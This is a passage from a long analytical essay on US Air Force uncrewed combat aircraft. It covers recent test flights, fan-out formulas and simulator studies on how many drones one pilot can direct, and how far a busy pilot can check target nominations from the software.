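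The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The missile came from an internal weapons bay, which the Fury lacks. Carrying missiles inside helps an aircraft stay hidden from radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). For delegation, the shot mainly shows that a second company's aircraft can carry out an operator's order to launch. The Air Force again checked the weapon connection and the response to commands on earlier flights, but the accounts give less detail than Anduril did about who gave which orders.

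### Australia and Turkey fired at real aircraft

On 8 December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120. The Royal Australian Air Force led the test with American support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Turkey's Kızılelma had fired two missiles earlier that month, at least one of them at a physical drone, as Trevithick notes.

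A physical target is a harder test than a digital one. A real sensor in the formation has to detect the target and track it accurately as it moves, the missile has to find it, and delays or errors in the shared track can make the shot miss. A digital target lets engineers test the chain of commands safely but leaves out many of those errors. The Australian and Turkish shots are therefore better evidence that an uncrewed jet can help bring down another aircraft, although a target drone doesn't jam or shoot back.

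The MQ-28 flew with two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7, according to Boeing's account in Defense Daily's *Ghost Bat CCA Fires AMRAAM In Manned-Unmanned Demo Against Fighter-Class Drone*. The E-7 is an airliner-sized aircraft with a large radar and a cabin of controllers who watch the air battle. These controllers can take on some of the work of directing CCAs because they don't also have a fighter to fly. But the E-7 has to stay well back to survive, and the added distance makes its signals to the CCAs easier to jam.

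An MQ-28 has since flown with an American F-15EX during the Valiant Shield exercise (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). Photographs of the two jets side by side can't show whether the fighter's crew gave the MQ-28 any orders.

### From one CCA to several in October 2026

In October 2026, the F-22 pilot flew with a single uncrewed aircraft, the YFQ-44A, ExecutiveGov reported. Shield AI says the aircraft ran its Hivemind software, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. If so, a pilot in a Lockheed Martin fighter gave orders to an Anduril aircraft running a third company's mission autonomy. That would be stronger evidence for the common standard than the February switch, because the orders came from another aircraft in flight.

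*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the flight as the first time an F-22 pilot had controlled the Fury. Only one Fury took part, so no F-22 pilot can have directed several by then.

Shield AI says its Hivemind software kept several CCAs in formation on 26 October and had them practise joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News reports that the company didn't disclose how many aircraft flew or which designs they were. The accounts also don't identify who gave the group its task. It could have been a fighter pilot directing the whole formation, one person on the ground, or a separate operator for each jet. If Shield AI's account is right, the flight shows that the software can coordinate several aircraft, but it can't show how many of them one busy pilot can direct.

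### Emerald Flag and the tests still missing

In September 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for CCAs, said the service had not yet flown them in a large-force exercise "for real" (UA.News, *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*). Officials rarely confirm that an unreported test has not been done.

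Emerald Flag, planned for December at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, is meant to fill that gap. Both CCA designs are due to fly with F-16s, F-22s and F-35s. The exercise is to include the first live demonstration of a complete attack sequence for the CCAs, according to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026). The force must find a threat, share its track, confirm it is a valid target, assign an aircraft to attack it and complete the engagement, with human authorisation where required. A pilot or another authorised operator may assign the attack to a crewed fighter or a CCA.

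This would test the identification step that the July shot left out, with many users on the network. Emerald Flag has usually focused on airborne networks and command systems, so it could also produce the first useful evidence about crowded links. The exercise had produced no public results by the start of December.

Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had by then flown to Florida from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, about 1,785 miles (2,900 kilometres) away, according to online flight trackers that UA.News cites. A ground station's direct radio link to a jet at 10,000 metres reaches only about 400 kilometres. The Air Force must therefore have passed control from station to station, used a satellite or another aircraft as a relay, or let the jets fly part of the way out of contact. It withheld details of the route for security reasons.

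The presence of four CCAs at an exercise doesn't show that one pilot directed all four. In the test most relevant to the imagined patrol, a single fighter pilot would direct three CCAs and face several contacts, at least one of them harmless, and the link would be jammed partway through. No public record describes such a flight. The Air Force might well keep one secret, since an enemy would learn from the results how much jamming the link can withstand, so the lack of public reports on jamming is weaker evidence than Bartlett's statement about large exercises.

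The accounts also omit the measurements needed to tell a dependable system from a good demonstration: how long pilots took to give an order, how often the software misunderstood one, how many attempts failed before the publicized one, and how well the pilots flew their own jets in the meantime.

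## How many uncrewed aircraft can one pilot direct?

Nobody has published a tested maximum for a pilot who is also flying and fighting. Officials and companies have mentioned figures from two to eight aircraft, and a simple formula shows how these figures could all be right.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can direct before performance falls. The idea comes from research on ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before it stops doing its job well enough. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure the number in practice. The usual formula is

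fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a CCA can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The fan-out is

60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

While the first CCA works alone for a minute, there is time to deal with four others, and then the first needs attention again.

This only holds for someone with nothing else to do. A lead pilot also has to fly, watch for threats, talk on the radio and perhaps fight. If all that takes half the pilot's time, only 37.5 seconds of each 75-second cycle are left for the CCAs, and

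37.5 ÷ 15 = 2.5,

so the pilot can direct two.

Directing even two CCAs would keep the pilot busy almost all the time. Earlier studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. If flying and fighting take up 50% of the pilot's time, the pilot can spend only another 20% on CCAs before reaching that level. That is 15 seconds in every 75, enough to direct one aircraft.

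The result also changes from minute to minute, because neglect time depends on what is happening around the aircraft. On a quiet patrol, a CCA might manage alone for ten minutes, and a full-time controller could in theory direct 41 of them. When a fast contact appears and the CCA needs a decision within ten seconds, the fan-out drops to 1.7. An estimate of how many aircraft one pilot can direct is therefore of little use without a description of the mission.

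### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula works best when the aircraft need attention at different times. In the imagined patrol, the same two contacts would probably trigger requests from all three CCAs at once. A pilot can solve only one complex problem at a time, so two of the aircraft would have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

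A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the person works out what to do, but the formula already counts that as interaction time. Noticing can take anything from seconds to minutes. If it takes 30 seconds in the example above, even a full-time controller's fan-out falls from 5 to

60 ÷ (15 + 30) + 1 = 2.3.

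A slow datalink has the same effect. If the pilot's picture is 30 seconds old, then however alert they are, they can't notice a problem until at least 30 seconds after it starts.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four identical simulated drones on two computer screens. The drones had to destroy air-defence targets before set deadlines. Their routes and targets were preplanned, so the operators mainly had to replan when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, arm and fire the weapons.

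Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. In a highly automated version where the software went ahead unless the operator stepped in, the prediction still fell by 36%. These reductions would cut a fan-out of five to one and three aircraft, respectively.

That 36% suggests that putting pilots on the loop may not let them direct many more CCAs. The operators had fewer decisions to make, but they still had to notice when something was going wrong. People with too little to do can also lose awareness because they get bored or trust the automation too much. Unlike fighter pilots, these operators had no aircraft of their own to fly.

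A pilot also has to guess how long each CCA can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated this guess from the robot's actual ability and found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle. The further the guess was from the truth, the lower the fan-out. For example, if a CCA can manage alone for 60 seconds but the pilot expects trouble after 30, the pilot will check on it too often and, by the original formula, can direct three aircraft instead of five. A pilot who guesses two minutes may leave the same CCA in trouble for a minute. A software update that changes how the CCA behaves could make even an experienced pilot's guesses wrong.

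Some evidence points the other way. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the largest team one person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. The robots surveyed an area much faster when the person didn't just help them in the order they needed it. Software could similarly sort requests to a lead pilot by urgency. But delays in these simulations only slowed the survey, while a CCA that has to wait near a hostile fighter may get shot down.

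### Pilots in simulators

The most direct evidence on how directing drones affects a fighter pilot's flying comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. McMullen and Grass (2013), in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, recruited 34 fighter aviators with between 400 and 3,200 flight hours. In an F/A-18 simulator, each had to hold close formation on a computer-controlled lead aircraft, with about 24 metres between cockpits. Holding that position demands constant attention, so any distraction shows up quickly, although pilots would not normally fly that close on a combat mission.

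Each pilot flew three measured five-minute runs. In the first, they only had to hold formation. They flew the other two in random order. In one, they also had to find a tank with the jet's own targeting pod, and in the other, they also had to direct drones from a tablet fixed beside the canopy.

The drone task required at least 36 actions. The pilot sent two reconnaissance drones to four suspected missile sites, examined the images and marked each site as safe or a threat. Then the pilot sent four armed drones against the missile launchers. The program always shot down the first two armed drones, so the pilot had to notice the losses and attack again.

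| Task during the run | Average distance from the leader |
|---|---|
| Formation flying only | 51 metres |
| Formation flying and the targeting pod | 73 metres |
| Formation flying and the drones | 86 metres |

Seventy-six percent of the pilots completed the drone task. Flying experience made no clear difference to how well they held formation while doing it.

The results are good evidence that a second task harms formation flying, but weaker evidence that directing drones harms it more than using a targeting pod does. These pilots knew the pod well and had only just learned to use the tablet. The researchers also had to read the distances off a replay screen every six seconds and smooth out jumps caused by the playback system. They left out one pilot who had strayed too far from the leader. Among the 25 remaining pilots who used the simulator for the newer F/A-18 model, the difference between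 the pod and the drones wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't give a maximum either, because every pilot had the same six drones. It suggests that a pilot can direct six fairly simple drones for five minutes, though pilots will fly less precisely and about one in four won't finish the job. The leader handled enemy aircraft, so the pilots didn't have to fight them at the same time.

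In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots sat in a simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and assigned 44 tasks to drones on a touchscreen map, starting with one drone and ending with seven. They didn't have to fly. Eight times, they received an instruction to look at a particular drone, and eye-tracking cameras measured how long they took to find it.

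The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots' awareness seemed to drop above two drones, although they had expected people to keep track of five to seven. But the differences weren't statistically significant, and the median with four drones was close to the median with two. The pilots also had more practice by the time they reached seven, which may have hidden some of the decline.

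When pilots were less sure where a drone was, they often looked at a different one first, frequently one they had just dealt with. This kind of mistake is more worrying than the delay. It adds a fraction of a second when pilots are only looking, but if a pilot mixes up two CCAs while giving an order, the wrong aircraft may leave its patrol area or turn on its radar.

In an earlier experiment in Munich, eight German Air Force pilots tested a prototype system for directing uncrewed aircraft in six simulated missions at three levels of difficulty. The researchers judged how well the pilots and the automation worked together mainly by workload and mission results. They wanted to find out what such a system needs, not how many aircraft one pilot can direct.

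### Three drones in a simulated air battle

In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, studied a situation much closer to the imagined patrol. They started from videos of nine former military pilots in a simulator. Each pilot had flown four air battles, directing three drones and their own fighter against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to destroy the enemy before a friendly bomber arrived.

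Andrews and colleagues used these videos to build a computer model of a pilot's workload. Every task gets a score for how much it demands of the pilot's eyes, ears, mind and hands, and the model adds up the scores of all the tasks the pilot is doing at once. A total above 60 means the pilot has more work than they can do effectively.

With three drones, the average workload was 42.3, compared with 33.8 without them. In the run Andrews and colleagues describe in detail, workload rose above 60 twice, peaking at 61. Both times, a radio call came in while the pilot was already busy with the battle. The pilots gave the drones orders by voice, so radio calls and drone orders competed for their hearing and speech. The average does not show these peaks, when a pilot is most likely to miss something.

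On average, 1.58 of the four enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones and 3.78 when the pilot fought alone. Three extra armed aircraft would probably help even if the pilot used them badly, so this difference doesn't show that the pilot directed the drones especially well.

In a longer study, Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, compared different kinds of orders. Steering a drone with commands such as "turn left 45 degrees" takes many orders to achieve one attack, so the model allowed 40 seconds for it. It allowed 10 seconds for an order to intercept a particular target and 5 for an order to attack one, with the software working out how. Here is what those times would mean for fan-out if a drone could always work alone for 60 seconds:

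| Kind of order | Time to give it | Fan-out for a full-time controller | Fan-out for a pilot with half their time free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 40 seconds | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Intercept this target | 10 seconds | 7 | 3.5 |
| Attack this target | 5 seconds | 13 | 6.5 |

The table probably makes steering look better than it is, since a drone that only follows headings would need new orders sooner than one that can carry out an attack by itself. It also leaves out the time a pilot needs to decide which target to attack.

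In Andrews' model, though, quicker orders hardly reduced the pilot's workload. It averaged 43.2 with steering commands and 42.2 with attack orders, because the pilot still had to fly, scan the sky and monitor the drones. But the average number of surviving enemy aircraft fell from 2.47 to 1.42. Better autonomy may therefore make a lead pilot more effective without making them much less busy.

The workload fell to 19.8 when the pilot stayed out of the fight and only directed the drones, using a mix of all three kinds of order. An average of 1.95 enemy aircraft survived, more than with attack orders alone. In this model, staying out of the fight reduced the pilot's workload far more than being able to give shorter orders did.

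Andrews concluded that a pilot could successfully command up to three drones while fighting four enemies, but modeled only the three-drone case and left the maximum to future research. In the model, all pilots are equally skilled and nothing unexpected happens, so real pilots' performance would probably vary more.

### What officials and companies claim

Starting in 2022, Air Force leaders suggested two to five CCAs for each crewed fighter, with two the most likely planning figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said the ratio was turning out to be "bigger than we thought", though the exact number is secret. He said fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload enough to allow the higher ratio.

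On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. In late 2022, the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, had suggested six or seven per fighter.

These figures came without published measurements of pilot performance. Kunkel drew on tests and simulations, so he may have had good evidence, but outsiders can't check what the pilots had to do or how often they made mistakes. Taiclet's claim covers what a pilot can control from an F-35, but not how well that pilot could fight at the same time. Lockheed Martin also has an interest in selling the F-35 as a command aircraft.

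The number of CCAs each pilot directs can also differ from the ratio of CCAs to fighters. If two F-22s fly with four CCAs, the ratio is 2:1 whether each pilot directs two or one pilot directs all four while the other protects them. CSIS describes hypothetical missions with two to ten CCAs per fighter, but these illustrate tactics and don't come from tests.

*Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that, as of December 2026, the public still didn't know how many CCAs the Air Force expected one person to manage. The ratios put forward by then ranged from 3:1 to 8:1. That month, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors were connected. He wanted the decisions that reach the pilot to be largely intuitive.

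Cropsey's warning came almost two years after Kunkel's optimistic remarks, but both may be right. Simple autonomy can make an order quick to give, but every extra CCA adds sensor data that the pilot has to understand first. If the pilot needs 20 seconds to work out what is going on and five seconds to give an order, the interaction time is 25 seconds. Demonstrations that count how many drones accept a pilot's orders don't measure the time the pilot spends understanding the situation, which is most of the total in this example.

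### Giving the job to someone else

If the pilot's attention is the limit, someone else could direct the CCAs: a second crew member in the fighter, a controller aboard an aircraft like the E-7 that took part in the Australian missile test, or an operator at a ground centre. In the first example, a full-time controller could direct five CCAs, while a pilot half occupied with other tasks could direct only two.

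Adding a second crew member requires no extra radio link, because they sit in the same aircraft as the pilot. McMullen and Grass saw their results as an argument for adding one, but they tested only pilots working alone and recommended a separate study with two-person crews. The two crew members would also have to spend time talking to each other. If that adds 5 seconds to each 15-second interaction, the fan-out falls from 5 to 4.

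The bigger problem is that the F-22 and F-35 have only one seat. The F/A-18F and F-15EX have two, but a second crew member puts another person at risk, and CCAs are being bought partly to risk fewer people.

Controllers on a command aircraft or on the ground can work in larger teams, but they too can lose track of what is happening. Like them, the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked at a desk and had nothing to fly, yet lost awareness was still the main cause of waiting. At a fan-out of five, a force of 24 CCAs would need five full-time controllers. Keeping each controller below 70% busy would reduce the fan-out to three, and the force would need eight controllers.

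### Quick reactions or a common plan

Who should direct the CCAs also depends on the mission. CSIS describes a trade-off between tactical responsiveness (how quickly the aircraft can adapt to what is happening around them) and unity of effort (all the forces working towards the same objective). A lead pilot is usually better placed to provide responsiveness, and a command centre to provide unity of effort.

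| Mission | Where CSIS's analysis favours control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Lead pilot | The enemy's reactions quickly change the situation |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command aircraft or ground centre | The CCAs have to work with ships and ground-based missiles |
| Planned attacks on supply lines | Command centre | The targets and timing are part of a larger plan |
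| Searching for ground targets that may have moved | Lead pilot | Nobody knows in advance exactly where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in close combat | Controllers with the troops | They can respond to changes on the ground |

In one of CSIS's examples, two F-35s with four CCAs each meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back and regroup. This requires ready-made tasks that the pilot can assign in moments. A distant controller could send the same order, but would first have to learn what the flight leader already knows.

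In another example, which supports central control, F-35s and CCAs are looking for enemy fighters when a command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a particularly valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The commander can send the CCAs to protect it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. This may be best for the whole force, but the lead pilot might not choose it, because the pilot may not know about the other attack and has good reason to keep the CCAs close.

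These campaigns are fictional, and CSIS doesn't measure how well either arrangement works. It calls for exercises and war games to find out. The U.S. Air Force slides already include several controllers with different roles, so the service could control the aircraft from different places on different missions, or even at different stages of the same flight.

### What a longer link costs

In the earlier jamming example, a jammer 200 kilometres from the CCA needed 25 times the transmitting power of an F-22 40 kilometres away. If a command aircraft sends the orders from 200 kilometres away instead, the jammer needs only as much power as the command aircraft. If the command aircraft is 400 kilometres away, the jammer needs only a quarter as much power as it does. These figures assume equal antennas. A large command aircraft can carry a bigger antenna and a more powerful transmitter, which would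 recover some of the loss.

A controller could also make up for that factor of 25 by sending data at roughly one twenty-fifth of the rate. But images would then take about 25 times as long to arrive, and a controller at a distant ground centre sees only what the network delivers. The lead pilot depends less on those images, having the fighter's own sensors and perhaps even a direct view of the contact.

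A ground centre that is too far away for a direct link also has to rely on relays. Each relay gives the enemy another target to jam or destroy, and many other users may be sharing its capacity. The delay is a smaller problem. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so a question and its answer take about half a second. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 125 metres in that time, which hardly matters for an order to patrol an area.

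Kunkel said one reason to keep CCAs tied to crewed aircraft is that the Air Force thinks a CCA is less likely to get cut off when a person is flying nearby, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

As a compromise, a ground centre could manage the CCAs on the way to the battle, and the lead pilot could take over when they get close to the enemy. This would free the pilot from routine work for most of the flight, but the pilot and the centre would both have to know who is in charge. Otherwise the centre might call a CCA back just as the pilot sends it forward, and on a poor link the aircraft might receive only one of the two orders.

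The handover may also come at a bad time. Suppose a ground centre is directing six CCAs near an F-22 when a jammer cuts the centre's link. If the pilot can still reach the CCAs, they suddenly have six aircraft to direct and may not know what the centre last ordered each one to do. Working that out takes time, so fan-out is lowest just after the pilot takes over. Planners who count on the pilot as a backup therefore have to base the number of CCAs on how many the pilot could take over in the middle of a fight, or how many could safely carry on without direction, rather than on how many the ground centre can handle.

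## How much choice over individual targets can a busy pilot exercise?

A pilot can keep four CCAs usefully employed and still have little control over which aircraft they attack. The pilot's control depends on whether each decision covers one contact or a whole class of them, how many seconds the decision allows, and what evidence arrives over the link. In one simulator experiment, pilots took about six seconds per order and rarely let the software's mistakes through, but their display made those mistakes visible. Public experiments haven't yet shown whether a pilot who is also flying and fighting could spot a misidentified airliner that quickly.

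### Four forms of control

A lead pilot can choose a target, approve one the software nominates, approve a class of target within a given area and time, or stop an attack under way.

Choosing a target requires the most information. To pick the fast contact over the slow one in the imagined patrol, the pilot has to see both, know roughly what each one is, and know what else is nearby. Positions for twelve contacts, at 500 bits each, total 6,000 bits and take 0.12 seconds to send at 50 kilobits a second. Evidence of identity takes much longer. If a small patch of image takes 1.6 seconds, patches of all twelve contacts take about 19 seconds, and the first is badly out of date by the time the last arrives.

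When the software nominates a target, the pilot needs evidence about only one contact. The pilot should also know which sensors the identification rests on and how certain it is. But the pilot can consider only what the software picked. If it nominates a fast contact and has missed a second fighter behind it, refusing the nomination won't alert the pilot to the second fighter.

A pilot can approve a class of target, such as any hostile fighter that enters the patrol area in the next ten minutes, with one order over the link, and the permission could in principle remain valid if the link is lost. But the pilot has to judge contacts that nobody has seen yet. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so to be sure that none will enter the patrol area in that time, the pilot would have to know about all traffic within 150 kilometres of its edge. Including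 the patrol area, that is about 103,000 square kilometres. That falls to about 11,000 square kilometres for a two-minute permission.

The pilot also has to know how reliably the software recognises a hostile fighter, which they can only learn beforehand.

To stop an attack, the pilot must know it has begun, what the target is and how much time is left, and the link must work in both directions. Suppose a CCA announces that it will fire in ten seconds, and each aircraft can transmit once every three seconds. The announcement may wait up to three seconds for its slot and the pilot's veto another three, which leaves as little as four seconds for the pilot to notice, decide and respond. With a slot every six seconds, the two waits can total 12 seconds, so the veto may arrive after the launch.

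| Form of control | What the pilot must know | What the link must carry | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Which contacts are nearby and what each one is | Positions and evidence for every candidate, then a short order | How to carry out the attack |
| Approve a nomination | What this contact is and why the software picked it | Evidence about one contact, then a yes or no | Which contacts the pilot considers |
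| Approve a class | What could enter the area in time, and how well the software recognises the class | One order in advance, and any cancellation | Which individual aircraft to attack |
| Stop an attack | What the CCA is attacking and how much time is left | A warning and a veto, both before the launch | Every attack the pilot doesn't stop in time |

### Four nominations in a minute

Suppose four CCAs each nominate a target within the same minute, and flying and fighting take up half the pilot's time. The other half is 30 seconds, so each decision gets

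30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 seconds.

The pilot spends some of that time finding the contact and pressing a button. The pilots in Shillig and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment typically took about half a second to find a drone on the map. If answering takes another second, six seconds are left. The pilot might spend two of them comparing the contact's position with the border and the nearest air route, two reading how the software identified it, and two checking for friendly aircraft nearby.

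With 7.5 seconds for each decision, a pilot has no time to question the data. Penney argues that pilots need to be able to "peel back the layers" of a combined picture and see which sensor supplied what. F-22 and F-35 pilots can already do this, though they rarely have to. Checking one nomination this way would mean neglecting the others.

Choosing targets unaided would take even longer. For a doctoral thesis at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), Dudek measured how long fighter pilots in a simulator took to give an uncrewed aircraft an order. The median was 8.9 seconds with touchscreen gestures, 9.1 by voice, and 10.4 when pilots looked at an object and pressed buttons on the controls. Under the best conditions, the times fell to about four to six seconds. At the median speeds,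 a pilot would run out of time just entering the order, so designs in which the software nominates targets and the pilot presses yes or no are better suited to short decision times.

The link also limits what the pilot can check. A 50-kilobit-per-second link that carries nothing else can transfer about 94 kilobytes per minute for each of the four aircraft. This is plenty for small image patches, but four one-megabyte images would take 80 seconds even after eightfold compression.

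The pilot doesn't have to divide the time equally. If three of the contacts are obviously fighters and take four seconds each, 18 seconds remain for the doubtful one. But the pilot has to know in advance which one is doubtful, so the software must be able to detect and report when an identification is uncertain. If it reported a wrong identification with high confidence, the pilot would spend only four seconds on that contact.

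Automating more of the pilot's own flying could free up time. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) deals with autopilots that manoeuvre a crewed fighter while its pilot handles other combat tasks, and points out that the pilot then has to divide attention between monitoring the autopilot and everything else. If such an autopilot freed three-quarters of the pilot's time instead of half, the pilot would have 11.25 seconds for each decision.

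Some nominations will still go unanswered. If each check takes ten seconds, the pilot can finish only three of the four in the 30 seconds available. The fourth CCA then holds fire if the pilot is in the loop, but attacks without a check if the pilot is on the loop.

### Software that proposes and software that criticises

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting software's recommendations without checking them properly. One possible remedy is for the pilot to decide first and the software to comment afterwards. Dudek compared this with the more usual arrangement, in which the software proposes a solution.

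Eight fighter pilots each flew one simulated mission with either kind of software. Every 20 seconds, a new group of ground objects appeared on the map, with an enemy target in the middle and usually a mixture of enemy and neutral objects around it. The pilots had to destroy all the enemy objects without damaging a neutral one. They could attack only the central target, but could set the direction of attack in 15-degree steps and choose between two fuses, which gave 48 combinations. In the hardest groups, only one or two combinations were right. The map showed the expected damage from each combination.

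The proposing software filled in the settings, and the pilot could change them. With the criticising software, the pilot submitted his or her own settings. If the software found a better solution, the pilot could accept it or keep the original. Dudek set the software to give bad advice on four of the 24 targets in each mission. The pilots knew that the software could make mistakes and that they were responsible for the result.

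| Result | Software proposes | Software criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per order | 6.3 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Share of attackable targets that pilots attacked | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Wrong orders when the software worked | 3 of 136 | 2 of 136 |
| Wrong orders when the software was faulty | 1 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Dudek had expected pilots to handle faults better with the criticising software, but they didn't. Three of the five wrong orders given with it came from pilots who copied its faulty solution without checking. In eight cases, pilots deliberately submitted bad settings to make the software show its own answer, using it to propose solutions rather than criticise theirs.

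All four wrong orders given with the proposing software came from pilots who changed the proposed settings and misjudged the effect, not from pilots who accepted a faulty proposal. This is evidence against the idea that people always accept what a machine suggests. Pilots also said that the criticising software's faults were more obvious but more confusing and harder to correct.

Dudek suggests using proposals for frequent, minor decisions and criticism for rare, important ones. Permission to shoot down an aircraft is both important and, in the busy minute, frequent, so it fits neither case. At the median times, four proposals would take about 25 of the pilot's 30 seconds, while four orders with the criticising software would take 42 seconds.

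These results may not carry over to a real cockpit. The pilots' own aircraft flew itself, so they did not have to fly it or fight with it. They met a fault on one target in six, which probably kept them alert. The sample was also small. Even if pilots really sent a wrong order for one faulty proposal in eight, a set of 24 faulty proposals would still produce at most one wrong order about 18% of the time.

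The most important difference is that the pilots' map correctly showed which objects were hostile and which were neutral, so they could see when a proposed attack would hit the wrong thing. If a CCA misidentifies an airliner as a fighter, the map will show it as hostile and the proposed attack will look right. The pilot can then catch the mistake only with information that doesn't depend on that identification.

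### When the software is wrong about the target

In another simulator experiment, participants did have to tell real targets from decoys. For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) recruited 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet to find enemy air defences.

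For each contact, the tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score. Under the mission's rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Scielzo and Lin made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score against each CCA's own data, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

Participants noticed the bad advice. On a five-point scale, their trust averaged 3.8 in missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.4 where it was bad or started badly. They also followed it less often in the bad missions, so they weren't approving everything automatically, but they still classified fewer contacts correctly. A pilot who stops trusting the software still has to identify the contact, and may have no better source of information.

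The order of mistakes also mattered, because trust didn't change significantly when the advice got better or worse partway through a mission. In combat, a few correct nominations early on could therefore make a pilot too trusting of a later wrong one, and a few early mistakes could make them reject good advice. However, trust seemed to reset with each new mission.

Each mission had five contacts and lasted up to 15 minutes, so these participants had up to three minutes per contact, 24 times the 7.5 seconds available to the pilot in the busy minute. A pilot in combat also won't always learn whether the last decision was right. On the other hand, half the participants weren't pilots, and the published accuracy results don't separate the two groups. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, which develops military training technology.

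A score also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. If 80% really meant a four-in-five chance, one in five attacks at the 80% threshold would hit a decoy. That might be tolerable when a mistake only wastes a missile, but not when the target could be an airliner.

### Trust after one aircraft misbehaves

A pilot with several CCAs has to decide which ones to trust. Earlier laboratory experiments found that one unreliable device can lower people's trust in reliable ones beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired.

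Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four CCAs, and in four of the scenarios one CCA was unreliable. The pilots had to watch for errors and then pick one CCA to attack a ground target. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper, appears to describe the same experiment while it was still under way. According to the slides, the unreliable aircraft lagged behind in formation before correcting itself. If a pilot didn't report the problem within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out.

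The pilots' trust in the other three CCAs didn't fall significantly. This suggests that experienced pilots can judge each aircraft separately, which would help them keep using the reliable ones. Giving the CCAs different names and apparent capabilities made no clear difference. The unreliable CCA took more mental effort to deal with, and pilots reported less effort with aircraft they trusted more.

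We can infer little about target approval from this result, though. The mistake was visible in the way the aircraft flew, and the pilots had 20 seconds to report it, compared with 7.5 seconds in the time budget. The pilots chose which CCA would attack, but the scenario supplied the target. With only 13 pilots, a moderate fall in trust could also easily have gone undetected. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that others need to repeat the experiment.

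Judging each CCA separately can also be a mistake. If one CCA misidentifies an airliner and the other three run the same software, they may well misidentify it too. The pilot should then trust all four less, so the pull-down effect would be the right response. A CCA that lags in formation, by contrast, may just have a faulty engine or sensor.

Pilots may want less information about CCAs as they gain experience with them. At a 2026 conference, Air Force officials said pilots first demanded as much data and detailed control as possible, then asked for less as they gained confidence through repeated practice, mostly in virtual environments. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) presents this as a way to reduce the burden on pilots. The pilots may have learned which data they don't need, or they may have stopped looking for mistakes that rarely appear during practice.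 To distinguish these explanations, the Air Force would have to put errors into the training without warning and count how many the pilots catch.

### Is a quick approval just a formality?

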